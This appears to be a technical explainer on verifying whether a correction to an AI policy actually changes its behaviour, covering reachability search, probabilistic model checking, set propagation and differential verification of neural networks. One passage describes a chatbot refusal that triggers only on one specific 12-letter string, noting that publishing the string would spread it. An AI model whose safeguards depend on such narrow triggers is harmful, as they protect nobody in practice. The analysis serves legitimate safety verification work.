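A system's own behavior can prevent an input from occurring. Kakade and Langford give the example of a row of 50 states with a goal at the right-hand end. An agent that picks at random among three actions, two of which move it left, needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. If it always moved right in one state, it would still need more than 200 million steps, even with the best choice of state. If it moved right in every state, it would need at most 49. Corrections that make little practical difference separately can therefore matter together, so a checker should also test them as a set.

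Other people's expectations can also keep a situation from arising. Suppose the robot sounds an alarm if anyone opens its parcel compartment without permission. Everyone in the building knows this, so nobody tries. A correction then removes the alarm. The logs contain no attempted theft, so the old and new versions behave identically on every logged input. Once people hear that the alarm is gone, some start stealing parcels.

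The lemma misses this because it compares two policies in one environment. Write M for the environment when the old version is installed and M′ for the environment when the new one is. The full difference has two parts:

J_M′(π′) − J_M(π) = [J_M(π′) − J_M(π)] + [J_M′(π′) − J_M(π′)].

The lemma covers the first bracket, which is zero here because nobody opens the compartment in M. The second bracket compares the same policy in two environments. If there are five thefts a year at 200 points each, it comes to −1,000. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* give separate versions of the lemma for one policy in two environments and for two policies in two environments.

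Adding an alarm is easier to check than removing one. If people have been stealing from a robot without an alarm, its logs contain thefts that the new version would respond to differently. The thefts may stop once the alarm is added, and someone who looked only at the new logs might wrongly conclude that the alarm was useless.

Researchers have studied such environments under several names. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) uses "Newcomb-like", a term taken from a puzzle in decision theory, for problems in which others know something about how an agent decides. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises work by Bell and colleagues, who showed that agents that learn the value of each action may fail to find the best policy in these environments. In *Local and Global Stability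 in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) allows the environment to change abruptly with the policy, as it can when opponents adapt.

A test limited to visited states fails when people learn what the system would do in a situation without seeing it happen, act differently as a result, and so change an outcome that matters. They might learn it from a manual, an announcement, the source code or an earlier version. For example, a fire officer might allow more people on the floor because the robot would clear the corridor in a fire. The robot's emergency response then affects how many people are on the floor, even in a year without a fire. The test can still work when people react to behavior they have seen. If staff walk more freely because they have seen the robot stop, the two versions have already differed on an input that occurred.

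This exception could excuse almost any correction, including A. Anyone who relies on it should therefore have to state who would react, how they would find out, and what they would do differently. The checker can then stage the situation to test the system's response and study the people's reaction separately.

### What counts as one input for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a model that acts by calling tools such as a search engine or a file system. Its input is its whole context, which includes the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far, the agent's earlier actions and everything the tools returned. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise defines a policy as a function from the complete history to probabilities over actions, and notes that in general no simpler summary of the past is sufficient.

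Suppose a correction makes an agent ask before it deletes files. A tester opens an empty conversation, types "clear out the old logs", and sees the agent ask. In use, the same sentence might arrive after forty tool calls and an earlier message telling the agent to stop asking questions. That is a different input, and the agent may well behave differently. If the product always adds long instructions of its own, the tester's empty conversation never occurs in use.

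Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* that replaying a real case requires both the text and the tools' hidden state, such as internal counters and which search index is in use. Their method restores that state at a saved decision, runs the agent's action and an alternative, and lets the same model finish both runs. The difference in final score is a noisy estimate of the decision's value. Replaying every decision is impractical, so they predict the values and check a random subset. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) changes the input instead, removing one of ten retrieved documents and replaying from that step to show how much the rest of the run depended on that document.

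Long histories almost never repeat exactly, so the acceptance criterion has to describe groups of them. The results can depend heavily on the grouping. Pouget and colleagues grouped Breakout states by a shrunken image of the screen, and then by the positions of the ball and paddle. With the second grouping, the share of states needed to regain 90 per cent of the reward rose from 10 to 40 per cent, while the share of steps using the policy's own choice fell from 54 to 41 per cent. For the file-deleting agent, grouping by the latest message alone would mix cases where the user has approved the deletion with cases where they haven't. The second row of the criterion could instead cover every context in which the agent is about to delete files without approval. The fourth row would cover contexts with approval, where the agent should continue to delete files without asking.

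## Work out which situations the system can reach

An acceptance criterion names the situations in which behaviour must change, but the checker must also find out whether the system can reach them. For a small system with a complete description, the checker can list the reachable inputs exactly, by hand or by computer. Larger systems need approximations, which support only some conclusions about a correction.

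### Searching a small model by hand

We can describe the delivery robot's situation by which room it is in and whether someone is about to cross its path, so twelve rooms give 24 states. Suppose the rooms lie in a row, with the door between rooms 5 and 6. At each step the robot drives into a neighbouring room, where there may or may not be a person. It starts in room 1 with nobody near, and the old version never stops for anyone.

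A graph search begins with the starting state, adds every state the robot could be in one step later, and continues until a step adds nothing new.

| Step | States added |
|---|---|
| 0 | Room 1 with nobody near |
| 1 | Room 2, with and without a person |
| 2 | Room 1 with a person; room 3, with and without |
| 3 | Room 4, with and without a person |
| 4 | Room 5, with and without a person |
| 5 | None, because the door is shut and the robot can only go back to room 4 |

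The system can reach 10 states. Correction A changes the robot's action in seven states, one for a person in each of rooms 6 to 12. The system can't reach any of those seven, so A never changes what the robot does. Correction B changes the action when a person is in room 3, a state the search finds at step 2.

Now suppose the staff sometimes leave the door open, and on one trip in 10,000 the robot drives through and finds someone about to cross its path in room 6. The search now continues past room 5 and adds this state. The state is a witness because the old version drives on and the corrected version stops. It is also decision-relevant, so A is no longer empty.

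The effect is still rare. If the robot makes 5,000 independent trips a year, the chance of at least one such encounter is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Stopping for a person was worth 9 points in the earlier example, so A is worth about 4.5 points a year, against 1,800 for B. A graph search cannot show this difference because it records only whether the robot can get from one state to another, so the result is the same whether that happens on one trip in ten or one in a billion.

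### Where the two versions first part

The calculation for A used only the old version's reachable set. A short proof shows that this set is always enough, and that any difference between the two versions within it changes how the system behaves.

Let μ(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s, and P(s′|s, a) the probability that the environment moves from s to s′ after action a. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, in which each state includes everything that the policy and the environment respond to. Under the old policy π, its probability is

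μ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

For the new policy π′, the formula has π′ in place of π and the same μ and P. Let R be the set of states in which the old version has more than zero probability of having to act. The first-divergence result has two halves:

- If π and π′ agree on every state in R, every trajectory has the same probability under both.
- If they differ on any state in R, at least one trajectory has a different probability.

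To prove the first half, take any trajectory. If the system acts only in states in R, the two products are equal factor by factor. Otherwise, find the first state outside R in which it acts. All the factors before that state are equal, so both versions have the same chance of reaching it by this path. That chance is zero for the old version because the state is outside R, so the whole trajectory has probability zero under both versions.

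For the second half, let t be the first step at which the old version can be in a state where the policies differ, and let s be such a state, reached at step t by a path with probability p > 0. The policies agree at every earlier state on the path, because t is the first such step, so both versions follow the path with probability p. In s, some action a has different probabilities under the two policies. The old version follows the path and then takes a with probability p × π(a|s), while the new version does so with a different probability, p × π′(a|s).

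The checker can therefore tell whether the correction changes anything by comparing the two versions in the states the old version can reach. If they agree in all of those states, searching again with the new version is unnecessary because it would find the same states. If they differ in any, the checker has to search again with the new version to see how far the change goes, as with the robot that can push the door open.

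Policies can differ without any visible effect. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate one optimal policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers computed everything each network could do in the simulation and found that 82 matched exactly, which made them "observationally indistinguishable". The researchers then gave five of these networks more jobs. With seven jobs, one network always finished, two never did, and the other two finished with probabilities of 94 and 17.6 per cent.

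As long as the taxi stops after five jobs, swapping one of these networks for another wouldn't change what it does. The networks behave differently only in situations the taxi can't reach within five jobs. Anyone who extends the operating conditions therefore has to repeat the comparison, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

### Letting a tool build the set

Once the policy is fixed, the robot and its building together form a Markov chain, a model in which each state has set probabilities for what comes next. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that builds such chains for trained policies. Much as in the search by hand, the tool runs the policy on a state to get its action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the chain to the program Storm, which calculates the probability of a given event, such as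 the robot ever meeting someone behind the door. This kind of calculation is called probabilistic model checking.

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a policy for maintaining three bridges. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year for 20 years, the policy chooses no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, within a shared budget. The full model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. Under the trained policy, the tool needed to build only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions to calculate a 3.55 per cent probability that a bridge would fail. This took 51 seconds.

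The policy did not leave all three bridges alone in any of the 27,856 states. A sensible-sounding correction that replaced this choice with minor maintenance would therefore change nothing for this policy and model before a bridge fails. Gross also changed the policy so that it carried out major maintenance wherever it would have replaced a bridge, and the probability of failure stayed at 3.55 per cent. That result alone does not show that the policy's behaviour stayed the same, because it could be spending its budget differently without affecting the probability of failure. A checker should compare the two versions' actions in each state as well as the final probabilities.

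The tool also skips states that can't affect the answer to the question being asked, which can mislead a checker. To find the probability that any bridge ever falls into poor condition, it needed only 5,174 states, because nothing that happens after the first bridge becomes poor can alter the answer. If a checker reused this smaller set for a correction about repairing poor bridges, the correction could appear to change nothing because the search had stopped too early.

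If a policy chooses actions at random, the search has to follow every action with a probability above zero. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares this search with one that follows only the most likely action in each state. The narrower search could miss a door that the robot pushes open once in a thousand visits. The paper also tests a search that follows every available action. This covers anything that any policy could do, but it gives only bounds on what the actual policy does, and it runs out of memory sooner.

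When even the policy's own chain is too large, a checker can sample it or simplify it. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes both approaches. Statistical model checking runs many simulations and estimates a probability with a margin of error. Predicate abstraction merges states with the same answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the robot beyond the door?", and searches the merged states. In the version the paper describes, a person has to supply the questions.

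### Moving a whole region at once

A robot's position can take any value, so a search cannot list its states one by one. Set propagation starts with a region of states, usually a box, and calculates a region that contains everywhere the system could be one step later. At each step, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the controller's output over the whole region, then uses the equations of motion to calculate where any output within those bounds could take the system.

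Suppose the delivery robot is x metres to the right of a corridor's centre line, where a negative x means it is to the left. At each step its controller moves it sideways by u = −x/2, so its next position is x + u = x/2. If it starts within 1 metre of the line, it will be within half a metre after one step and a quarter of a metre after two.

A simple box calculation gives a much worse answer. When x lies between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that a robot on the right always steers left, so it includes a robot at the far right steering further right. The box extends 2.25 metres on either side after two steps and 3.375 metres after three.

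Cutting the box into pieces narrows the computed range. For the right half, x lies between 0 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0, so the next position is between −0.5 and 1. The left half mirrors this, and together they cover −1 to 1. With four equal pieces, the range shrinks to −0.75 to 0.75. More pieces require more calculation, and the amount rises steeply when the state has many dimensions and each needs cutting.

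The two halves also show that a robot within 1 metre of the line will still be within 1 metre after the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the robot stays in that region. Engineers call such a region an invariant set. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) looks for invariant sets for neural controllers, including cases where someone disturbs the controller's readings by a limited amount at every step.

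### What an approximate set can prove

The boxes in the corridor are over-approximations because they contain every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. A log of past trips is an under-approximation because it contains only states that have occurred, and others could occur too. A checker can therefore use the boxes to show that a state is unreachable and the log to show that a state is reachable.

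| Set the checker has | The versions differ somewhere in it | The versions agree everywhere in it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reachable set | The correction changes behaviour | The correction is empty |
| Over-approximation | Undecided, because the input may be unreachable | The correction is empty |
| Under-approximation | The correction changes behaviour | Undecided, because a reachable input may be missing |

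A change in behaviour still has to occur on a decision-relevant input before the correction counts as non-empty.

Suppose a correction makes the robot steer harder when it is more than 1.2 metres from the centre line. After one step, the uncut box extends to 1.5 metres, so it includes positions where the original and corrected versions differ, but the robot never reaches those positions. Inputs like these are called *false witnesses*, and the ones in this example disappear when the checker cuts the box in half.

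Boxes also produce false witnesses because they include combinations of values that never occur together. A robot that slows down near people might sometimes drive at 2 metres per second and sometimes pass 20 centimetres from someone. A box that covers both values also includes the case where the robot does both at once. The checker needs a tighter set to rule out such a case, or a log entry or realistic simulation in which it happens to confirm it.

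In ordinary safety work, over-approximating the reachable situations is the cautious choice. If the oversized region stays clear of the wall, the robot cannot hit it, and the worst that can go wrong is a false alarm. But over-approximation is risky when the goal is to show that a correction works, because the region can include false witnesses, which are situations where the correction changes what the system does but which the system can't reach. A false witness makes an empty correction look effective, and a coarser calculation produces more of them.

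Errors in under-approximations are harder to notice. A year's log of 5,000 trips would probably contain no meeting behind the open door, even though one is possible. Running more simulations does not always help. Wang and colleagues designed an attack on a neural controller and found a weakness that exhaustive random simulation had missed.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

Working out which situations a system can reach is harder when it uses a camera, because the checker has to specify which images can occur. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a neural network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. The network receives an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale picture from a camera on the wing. The aircraft's state consists of its distance p from the centre line and the angle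 θ between its heading and the runway. The network estimates both from the picture, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate plausible pictures, so they didn't have to cover every possible combination of 128 pixel values. They collected 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, with the aircraft at different positions and angles along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator takes p, θ and two further numbers, which stand for variations such as whether a painted dash is in view. They fed its pictures into the controller, which combined the two into a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

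They divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated picture could cause. They used the equations of motion and these bounds to list the cells where the aircraft might be next. Repeating this step gave an over-approximation of everywhere the aircraft could go.

The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position within the runway's 20-metre width, as long as it starts out pointing roughly along the runway. They could not determine whether it stays on from some cells near the edge where it points outwards. When the aircraft started anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. From then on, a correction that altered the steering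 only near the runway's edge would not affect what the aircraft does, provided that the aircraft sees only pictures the generator can produce.

Katz and colleagues tested how well the generator covered real inputs by measuring the distance from each simulator picture to the closest picture the generator could make. The distances showed that an alternative generator left out large parts of the painted centre line. But the researchers used the same pictures for training and for this test, so the results are little evidence of how well the generator covers rain, dusk or another runway. They had also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs, because extreme values produced odd-looking pictures. A checker who does this should confirm that the discarded pictures are implausible, since each one removed makes it easier to conclude that a correction changes nothing in situations that occur.

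The calculation also overestimated the reachable set more than necessary. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the excess to the two problems seen in the corridor. The older method loses the link between state and steering within a step, and it repeatedly wraps the result in new boxes. They reduced both problems by treating several rounds of picture, steering and movement as one large network. The older method's final reachable set was 175 per cent larger than theirs. They also analysed an emergency braking system whose generated images had 24 times as many output values, and proved some of that system's states safe, which the older method could not do for any of them.

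### How large a system these methods can handle

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, using versions that advance in fixed time steps. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | Numbers in the state | Steps | Fastest successful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 seconds |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 13.3 seconds |
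| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 seconds |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 265.1 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | None |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | None |

Their own tool, CLIPPER, handled 10 of the 12 problems, and no other tool solved either of the remaining two. For the airplane and three other problems, the required property was false, so success meant calculating the reachable set. The spacecraft's state has only four numbers, so difficulty depends not only on dimension but also on how the equations bend and turn the region.

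These tasks are small compared with a year in an office building. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which kept the previous year's 12 problems. In the cruise control problem, the network has five layers of 20 neurons, and the task is to check whether the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. In the unicycle problem, the controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the unicycle starts in a tiny region, with its first coordinate between 9.5 and 9.55.

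Dividing the state into cells soon becomes impossible as dimensions are added. Dividing each of the aircraft's two numbers into 128 intervals gave 16,384 cells. Four numbers would give about 268 million, and twelve would give about 2 × 10²⁵. Dividing each of the 128 pixels into just "dark" and "light" would give about 3 × 10³⁸. Newer tools avoid a uniform grid and divide cells only where the result is too loose, but a hard problem can still need very many divisions.

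More computing power cannot correct a wrong description of the environment, such as a model of the office in which the door is always shut when the real door is sometimes open. Gross warns that the bridge model uses invented deterioration rates, so readers should not treat its probabilities as predictions for real bridges.

The model's time span can also hide effects. The bridge policy learned to do less maintenance as the end of the 20 years approached, because the model did not include later failures. When Gross made the policy act as if it were always in the last four years, the probability of failure rose from 3.55 to 7.5 per cent. A correction that prevented a collapse in year 21 would show no benefit in this model.

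The first-divergence result also assumes that P is the same for both versions, so it does not cover people's reactions to a correction, such as the thefts that followed the removal of the robot's alarm. A checker can build a second model to represent the building after the correction, but somebody has to predict how the occupants will react.

### When almost any input is possible

Exact search can work for a language model if the environment allows only a few prompts. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used five small open models to choose the moves in three simple games. In one, the player crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. A fixed text explains the rules, and only the player's position changes from one prompt to the next. The researchers' tool writes the prompt for a state, reads the model's chosen move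 and adds the states that move can lead to. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer.

The largest set of states, for a stock-trading game, had 691. One model took more than four hours to get through 17 states of the lake game and exceeded the five-hour limit in the trading game. Faster hardware would shorten these runs, but the method still wouldn't work for a product where users can type anything, because it relies on a short list of possible prompts.

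In a chatbot, almost any string is reachable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages that are 20 pieces long. A user could type any of them by accident or as a joke, or paste it from another program, so it is hard to argue that a particular message has a probability of exactly zero. If two versions of the chatbot respond differently to any of these messages, the correction has a witness under the strict definition. If that message is also decision-relevant, the correction is not empty. Nearly every correction passes this test, so passing it is almost no evidence that the correction matters.

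Suppose a correction makes a chatbot refuse a dangerous request only if the message also contains one specific sequence of 12 letters. There are about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ such sequences. Even if users sent a billion random 12-letter messages every day for a year, the chance of a single match would be about four in a million. The correction changes how the chatbot responds to some possible messages, but in practice it protects nobody. If someone then posted the sequence online, thousands of people might paste it into the chatbot that same evening.

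An input like this differs from an ordinary question only in probability, and the checker has to apply probability to groups of inputs. Almost every long message, including most of those that people will actually send, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring during the year, so the checker can't ignore a message just because it is that unlikely. The checker needs the total probability of all the inputs on which the versions differ, together with how much the difference matters on each.

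No reachability tool can calculate this total without a model of what people write. A language model could generate plausible messages, much as the second network generated plausible runway pictures, but it too might miss the kinds of message that its training data lacked. Samples of real conversations are a better guide to common requests, though they can easily miss rare ones.

Checking reachability is still useful for the parts of an agent's input and output that users do not control. The operator decides which tools the agent has, which folders it can open and which instructions precede every conversation. A checker can list these and search them to find which situations the agent can reach. If a correction changes only how the agent calls a payment tool, and the product doesn't include one, the correction will not change what the agent does there, whatever users type.

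## Prove that two versions agree or differ on a set of inputs

Once a checker has a set of inputs that the system can reach, they compare the old and new versions on all of them. They can run both versions on every input in a short list, but a set such as "every position within 1 metre of the centre line" has infinitely many members, so they need a proof. Researchers developed most of the methods below to prove that a neural network still behaves as before after its maker compresses it by removing neurons or rounding off weights. The same kind of proof would show that a correction changes nothing on those inputs.

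### Two kinds of agreement

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses two standard definitions. Let f₁ be the old network, f₂ the new one and X the set of inputs.

- The networks are *ε-equivalent* on X if their outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε on every input in X.
- They are *Top-1 equivalent* on X if the output with the highest score in f₁ also has the highest score in f₂, for every input in X.

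Neither kind of agreement implies the other. Suppose the delivery robot's old network scores driving on at 5.00 and stopping at 4.98, and the new one scores them at 4.99 and 5.00. No score has moved by more than 0.02, but the robot now stops. If a correction adds 10 to both scores, the outputs differ by 10 but the robot does what it did before. Top-1 equivalence is therefore the right test for a policy that takes the highest-scoring action. The checker should also check how the policy breaks ties, because the networks still count as agreeing under the definition if the new one scores stopping and driving on equally.

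A tolerance suits a policy whose output is the action, such as a steering angle. Only a difference of zero shows that the correction changes nothing, so with a small positive ε, the checker also has to show that the differences don't build up. The corridor robot from the previous section halves its distance from the centre line at every step. If the new version's sideways movement from the same position differs from the old one's by at most 1 centimetre, each step halves the gap between their paths and then adds at most 1 centimetre, so the paths never get more than 2 centimetres apart. A robot whose movements didn't depend on its position could be a metre from the old version's path after 100 steps.

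If a policy picks actions at random according to their scores, the checker should compare each action's probability under the two versions. A robot that stops 51 per cent of the time and one that stops 99 per cent of the time have the same top choice but behave very differently.

### Why separate bounds are not enough

Each layer of the networks in this section multiplies the incoming values by weights, adds constants, and usually applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

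Suppose the old network computes ReLU(x − 1) and the new one computes ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 5). The system can only reach values of x from 0 to 4. A checker who bounds each network separately finds that both outputs lie between 0 and 3. These bounds alone allow one output to be 3 while the other is 0, so the difference could be anywhere from −3 to 3.

This calculation doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same x. Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bound, but no number of pieces would bring it to exactly zero. Where x is above 1, a piece of width 0.01 still leaves a possible difference of up to 0.01 in either direction, and covering the range from 1 to 4 would take 300 such pieces.

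*Differential verification* processes both networks together and carries a bound on their difference from layer to layer. The networks need the same shape, so the checker adds a second neuron to the old one. This neuron also computes ReLU(x − 5), but the checker multiplies its result by 0 so that the old network's output stays the same. The table shows the calculation for two ranges of x, where the difference is the new value minus the old one.

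| Step | New value, x from 0 to 4 | Difference | New value, x from 0 to 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 to 6 | 0 |
| First neuron before ReLU | −1 to 3 | 0 | −1 to 5 | 0 |
| First neuron after ReLU | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| Second neuron before ReLU | −5 to −1 | 0 | −5 to 1 | 0 |
| Second neuron after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 2 |

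The two networks differ only in the output weight on the second neuron, which is 2 in the new network and 0 in the old one. For inputs from 0 to 4, that neuron is always zero, so the outputs are identical and the correction changes nothing. For inputs from 0 to 6, the neuron can reach 1, so the outputs can differ by up to 2.

The bound could be loose, so the checker confirms the difference by running both networks at x = 6, where the old one gives 5 and the new one gives 7. If the system can reach x = 6, that input is a witness, meaning a concrete case where the correction changes the network's output.

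### How VeryDiff works

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, applies this idea to larger networks. It describes sets of values with *zonotopes*, in which each value is a constant plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. For example, an x between 0 and 4 becomes 2 + 2e, where e is one such unknown. Both networks use the same e, so anything they have in common cancels when the tool subtracts one from the other.

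A zonotope can't represent ReLU's bend exactly, so the tool replaces the bend with a straight line and adds a new unknown to cover the error. In the example, the old network's ReLU(x − 1) becomes 1.125 + 1.5e + 0.375a, where a is the new unknown. The new network's first neuron becomes 1.125 + 1.5e + 0.375b, with its own unknown b. Subtracting these leaves 0.375(b − a), which can be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.75. That range is much narrower than −3 to 3, but the two neurons are identical, so the difference should be zero. VeryDiff removes the remaining error by tracking the difference as a separate zonotope.

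1. The tool gives both networks the same set of inputs and sets the difference to zero.
2. At each layer of weights, it updates the difference. Let h₁ and h₂ be the values that arrive in the old and new networks, W₁ and W₂ the weights, and b₁ and b₂ the constants. The new difference is W₁(h₂ − h₁) + (W₂ − W₁)h₂ + (b₂ − b₁). The first term passes on the earlier difference, and the others add what this layer contributes.
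3. At each ReLU, it checks whether the neuron's input is always positive, always negative or could be either, in each network. This gives nine combinations. If both are always positive, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are always negative it becomes zero. The tool can handle six of the combinations without adding any new error to the difference. For the other three it adds an unknown.
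4. After the last layer, it compares the bound on the difference with ε.
5. If the bound is too large, it cuts the set of inputs in half and repeats the process on each half.

The method suits corrections that change few weights because the difference in step 2 stays at zero in every layer before the first changed weight. Teuber and colleagues warn that the advantage may shrink as the two versions' weights differ more.

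VeryDiff may also fail to settle a question, because it splits the set of inputs only along the input axes and is not guaranteed to finish. Like the other equivalence tools that Teuber and colleagues discuss, it does not rigorously account for rounding errors. A proof that two versions agree exactly therefore applies only to arithmetic without rounding, and two nearly equal scores could still come out in a different order on a real chip.

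### What VeryDiff has proved

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with several other tools. The strongest was α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier that has to treat the two networks as one large network. In each test, the second network was a copy of the first with some neurons or weights removed, and it was sometimes trained further afterward.

| Networks | Proofs of agreement, VeryDiff | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Differences found, VeryDiff | Differences found, α,β-CROWN | Median speedup |
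|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 | 153 | 150 | 15 times |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 62 | 110 | 517 times |
| Particle physics | 77 | 18 | Not compared | Not compared | 325 times |

The speedups cover only problems that both tools solved. The speedup for digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings made it spend 80 per cent of its time refining bounds. The first two rows concern ε-equivalence, and the third a version of top-choice agreement described below.

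α,β-CROWN found more differences between the digit networks, probably because it actively searches for inputs that break the claim. A checker who doesn't know whether a correction is empty should therefore run a search as well as a proof tool.

The networks were small. Those for collision avoidance had five inputs and layers of 50 neurons. The largest digit network had 784 inputs and three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights. The sets of inputs for the digit networks were also narrow. Each set started from one of 100 reference images, and either every pixel could change slightly or up to 24 pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed. A proof for one set covers only small variations of one picture, so a robot that sees a whole building would need a great many proofs.

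### Why a small difference does not settle the top choice

Most robots that choose between a few actions need Top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the two versions doesn't help prove it, and in their tests the tracking slowed the tool down.

Suppose the robot can drive on or stop, and let the margin be the score for driving on minus the score for stopping. VeryDiff has shown that the new margin is never more than 0.3 below the old one. If the old robot drives on, its margin is at least 0, so the new margin is at least −0.3, which doesn't prove that the new robot drives on too. A bound of 0.001 would have the same problem for inputs where the old margin is almost zero. The difference bound helps only if the old margin is known to be at least 0.3, or if the bound is exactly zero, as in the worked example.

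Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker kind of agreement, *δ-Top-1 equivalence*. The new network must make the same choice wherever the old one has a confidence of at least δ. Confidence here comes from the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If output i has a confidence of at least δ, then (1 − δ) exp(zᵢ) is at least δ times the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the other outputs. It is therefore at least δ exp(zⱼ) for each of them. Taking logarithms gives

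zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. Wherever the old robot is at least 90 per cent confident in driving on, its margin is at least 2.2. If the correction never lowers the margin by more than 0.3, the new robot drives on there too.

This made proofs possible on much larger sets of inputs. For the particle physics networks, tracking the difference made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster at a confidence of 99 per cent. But some of the guarantees were very weak. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the old network's confidence was at least 99.99999 per cent.

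A certificate of this kind cannot show that a correction changes nothing, because it leaves out the inputs on which the old version has low confidence, and a small correction is most likely to change the choice there. It can still save work, since the checker then needs to search only those inputs for differences between the two versions.

### Agreement on most inputs

A single exception is enough to defeat a proof of agreement. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, prove something weaker, that the outputs differ by no more than ε on at least a share γ of the inputs. Their tool tracks the difference between the networks much as VeryDiff does and ends with two linear functions of the input, one always below the difference and one always above it. It calculates the mean and variance of each function, assuming that the inputs vary independently. It then uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits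 how often a quantity with a small variance can stray far from its mean:

P(Z − E[Z] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

Here Z is the quantity, E[Z] its mean, σ² its variance, M the furthest it can get from the mean, and t a given distance from the mean. An older method, PROVEN, uses an inequality that accounts for the range but not the variance. Compression usually changes a network's output by a small, steady amount, so including the variance gives a better bound.

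The guaranteed share can still be far below the true share. In an example from the paper, x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the lower function is 0.09x − 0.45, the upper function is 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. The upper function never exceeds 0.5, and the lower function stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56. The networks therefore agree on at least 78 per cent of the range. SimCert's formula guarantees only 23.6 per cent, and the older formula guarantees 13.9 per cent.

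In the largest test, Li and colleagues removed 1 to 15 per cent of an image classifier, let 30 pixels vary, and measured how much those pixels could change before the guarantee failed. With a proof that allowed exceptions on 0.01 per cent of the inputs, the pixels could change 9 to 20 per cent more than with a proof that allowed none.

SimCert measures its share by the volume of the input set, or by a probability distribution that the checker assumes, so the share may not match how often those inputs occur in use. In the worked example, the two networks agree exactly on five sixths of the range from 0 to 6, but if nearly all the inputs in use fall between 5 and 6, the networks differ nearly all the time. The mismatch is much larger for camera images. Two versions of the robot's policy could agree on 99.99 per cent of all possible pictures, nearly all of which are noise, and still act differently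 whenever a person is in view.

### Reusing a proof after an update

Many verifiers split a problem into cases, such as whether a certain neuron's input is positive or negative, until each case is easy enough to prove. *Incremental verification* reuses some of this work after the network is updated, so that each new proof doesn't have to start from scratch.

In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save the tree of cases from the first proof, remove the splits that helped little, and start the second proof from what is left. In their small example, this reduces the cases to bound from nine to three. On standard tests, the method was on average 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for collision avoidance, with a maximum of 43 times.

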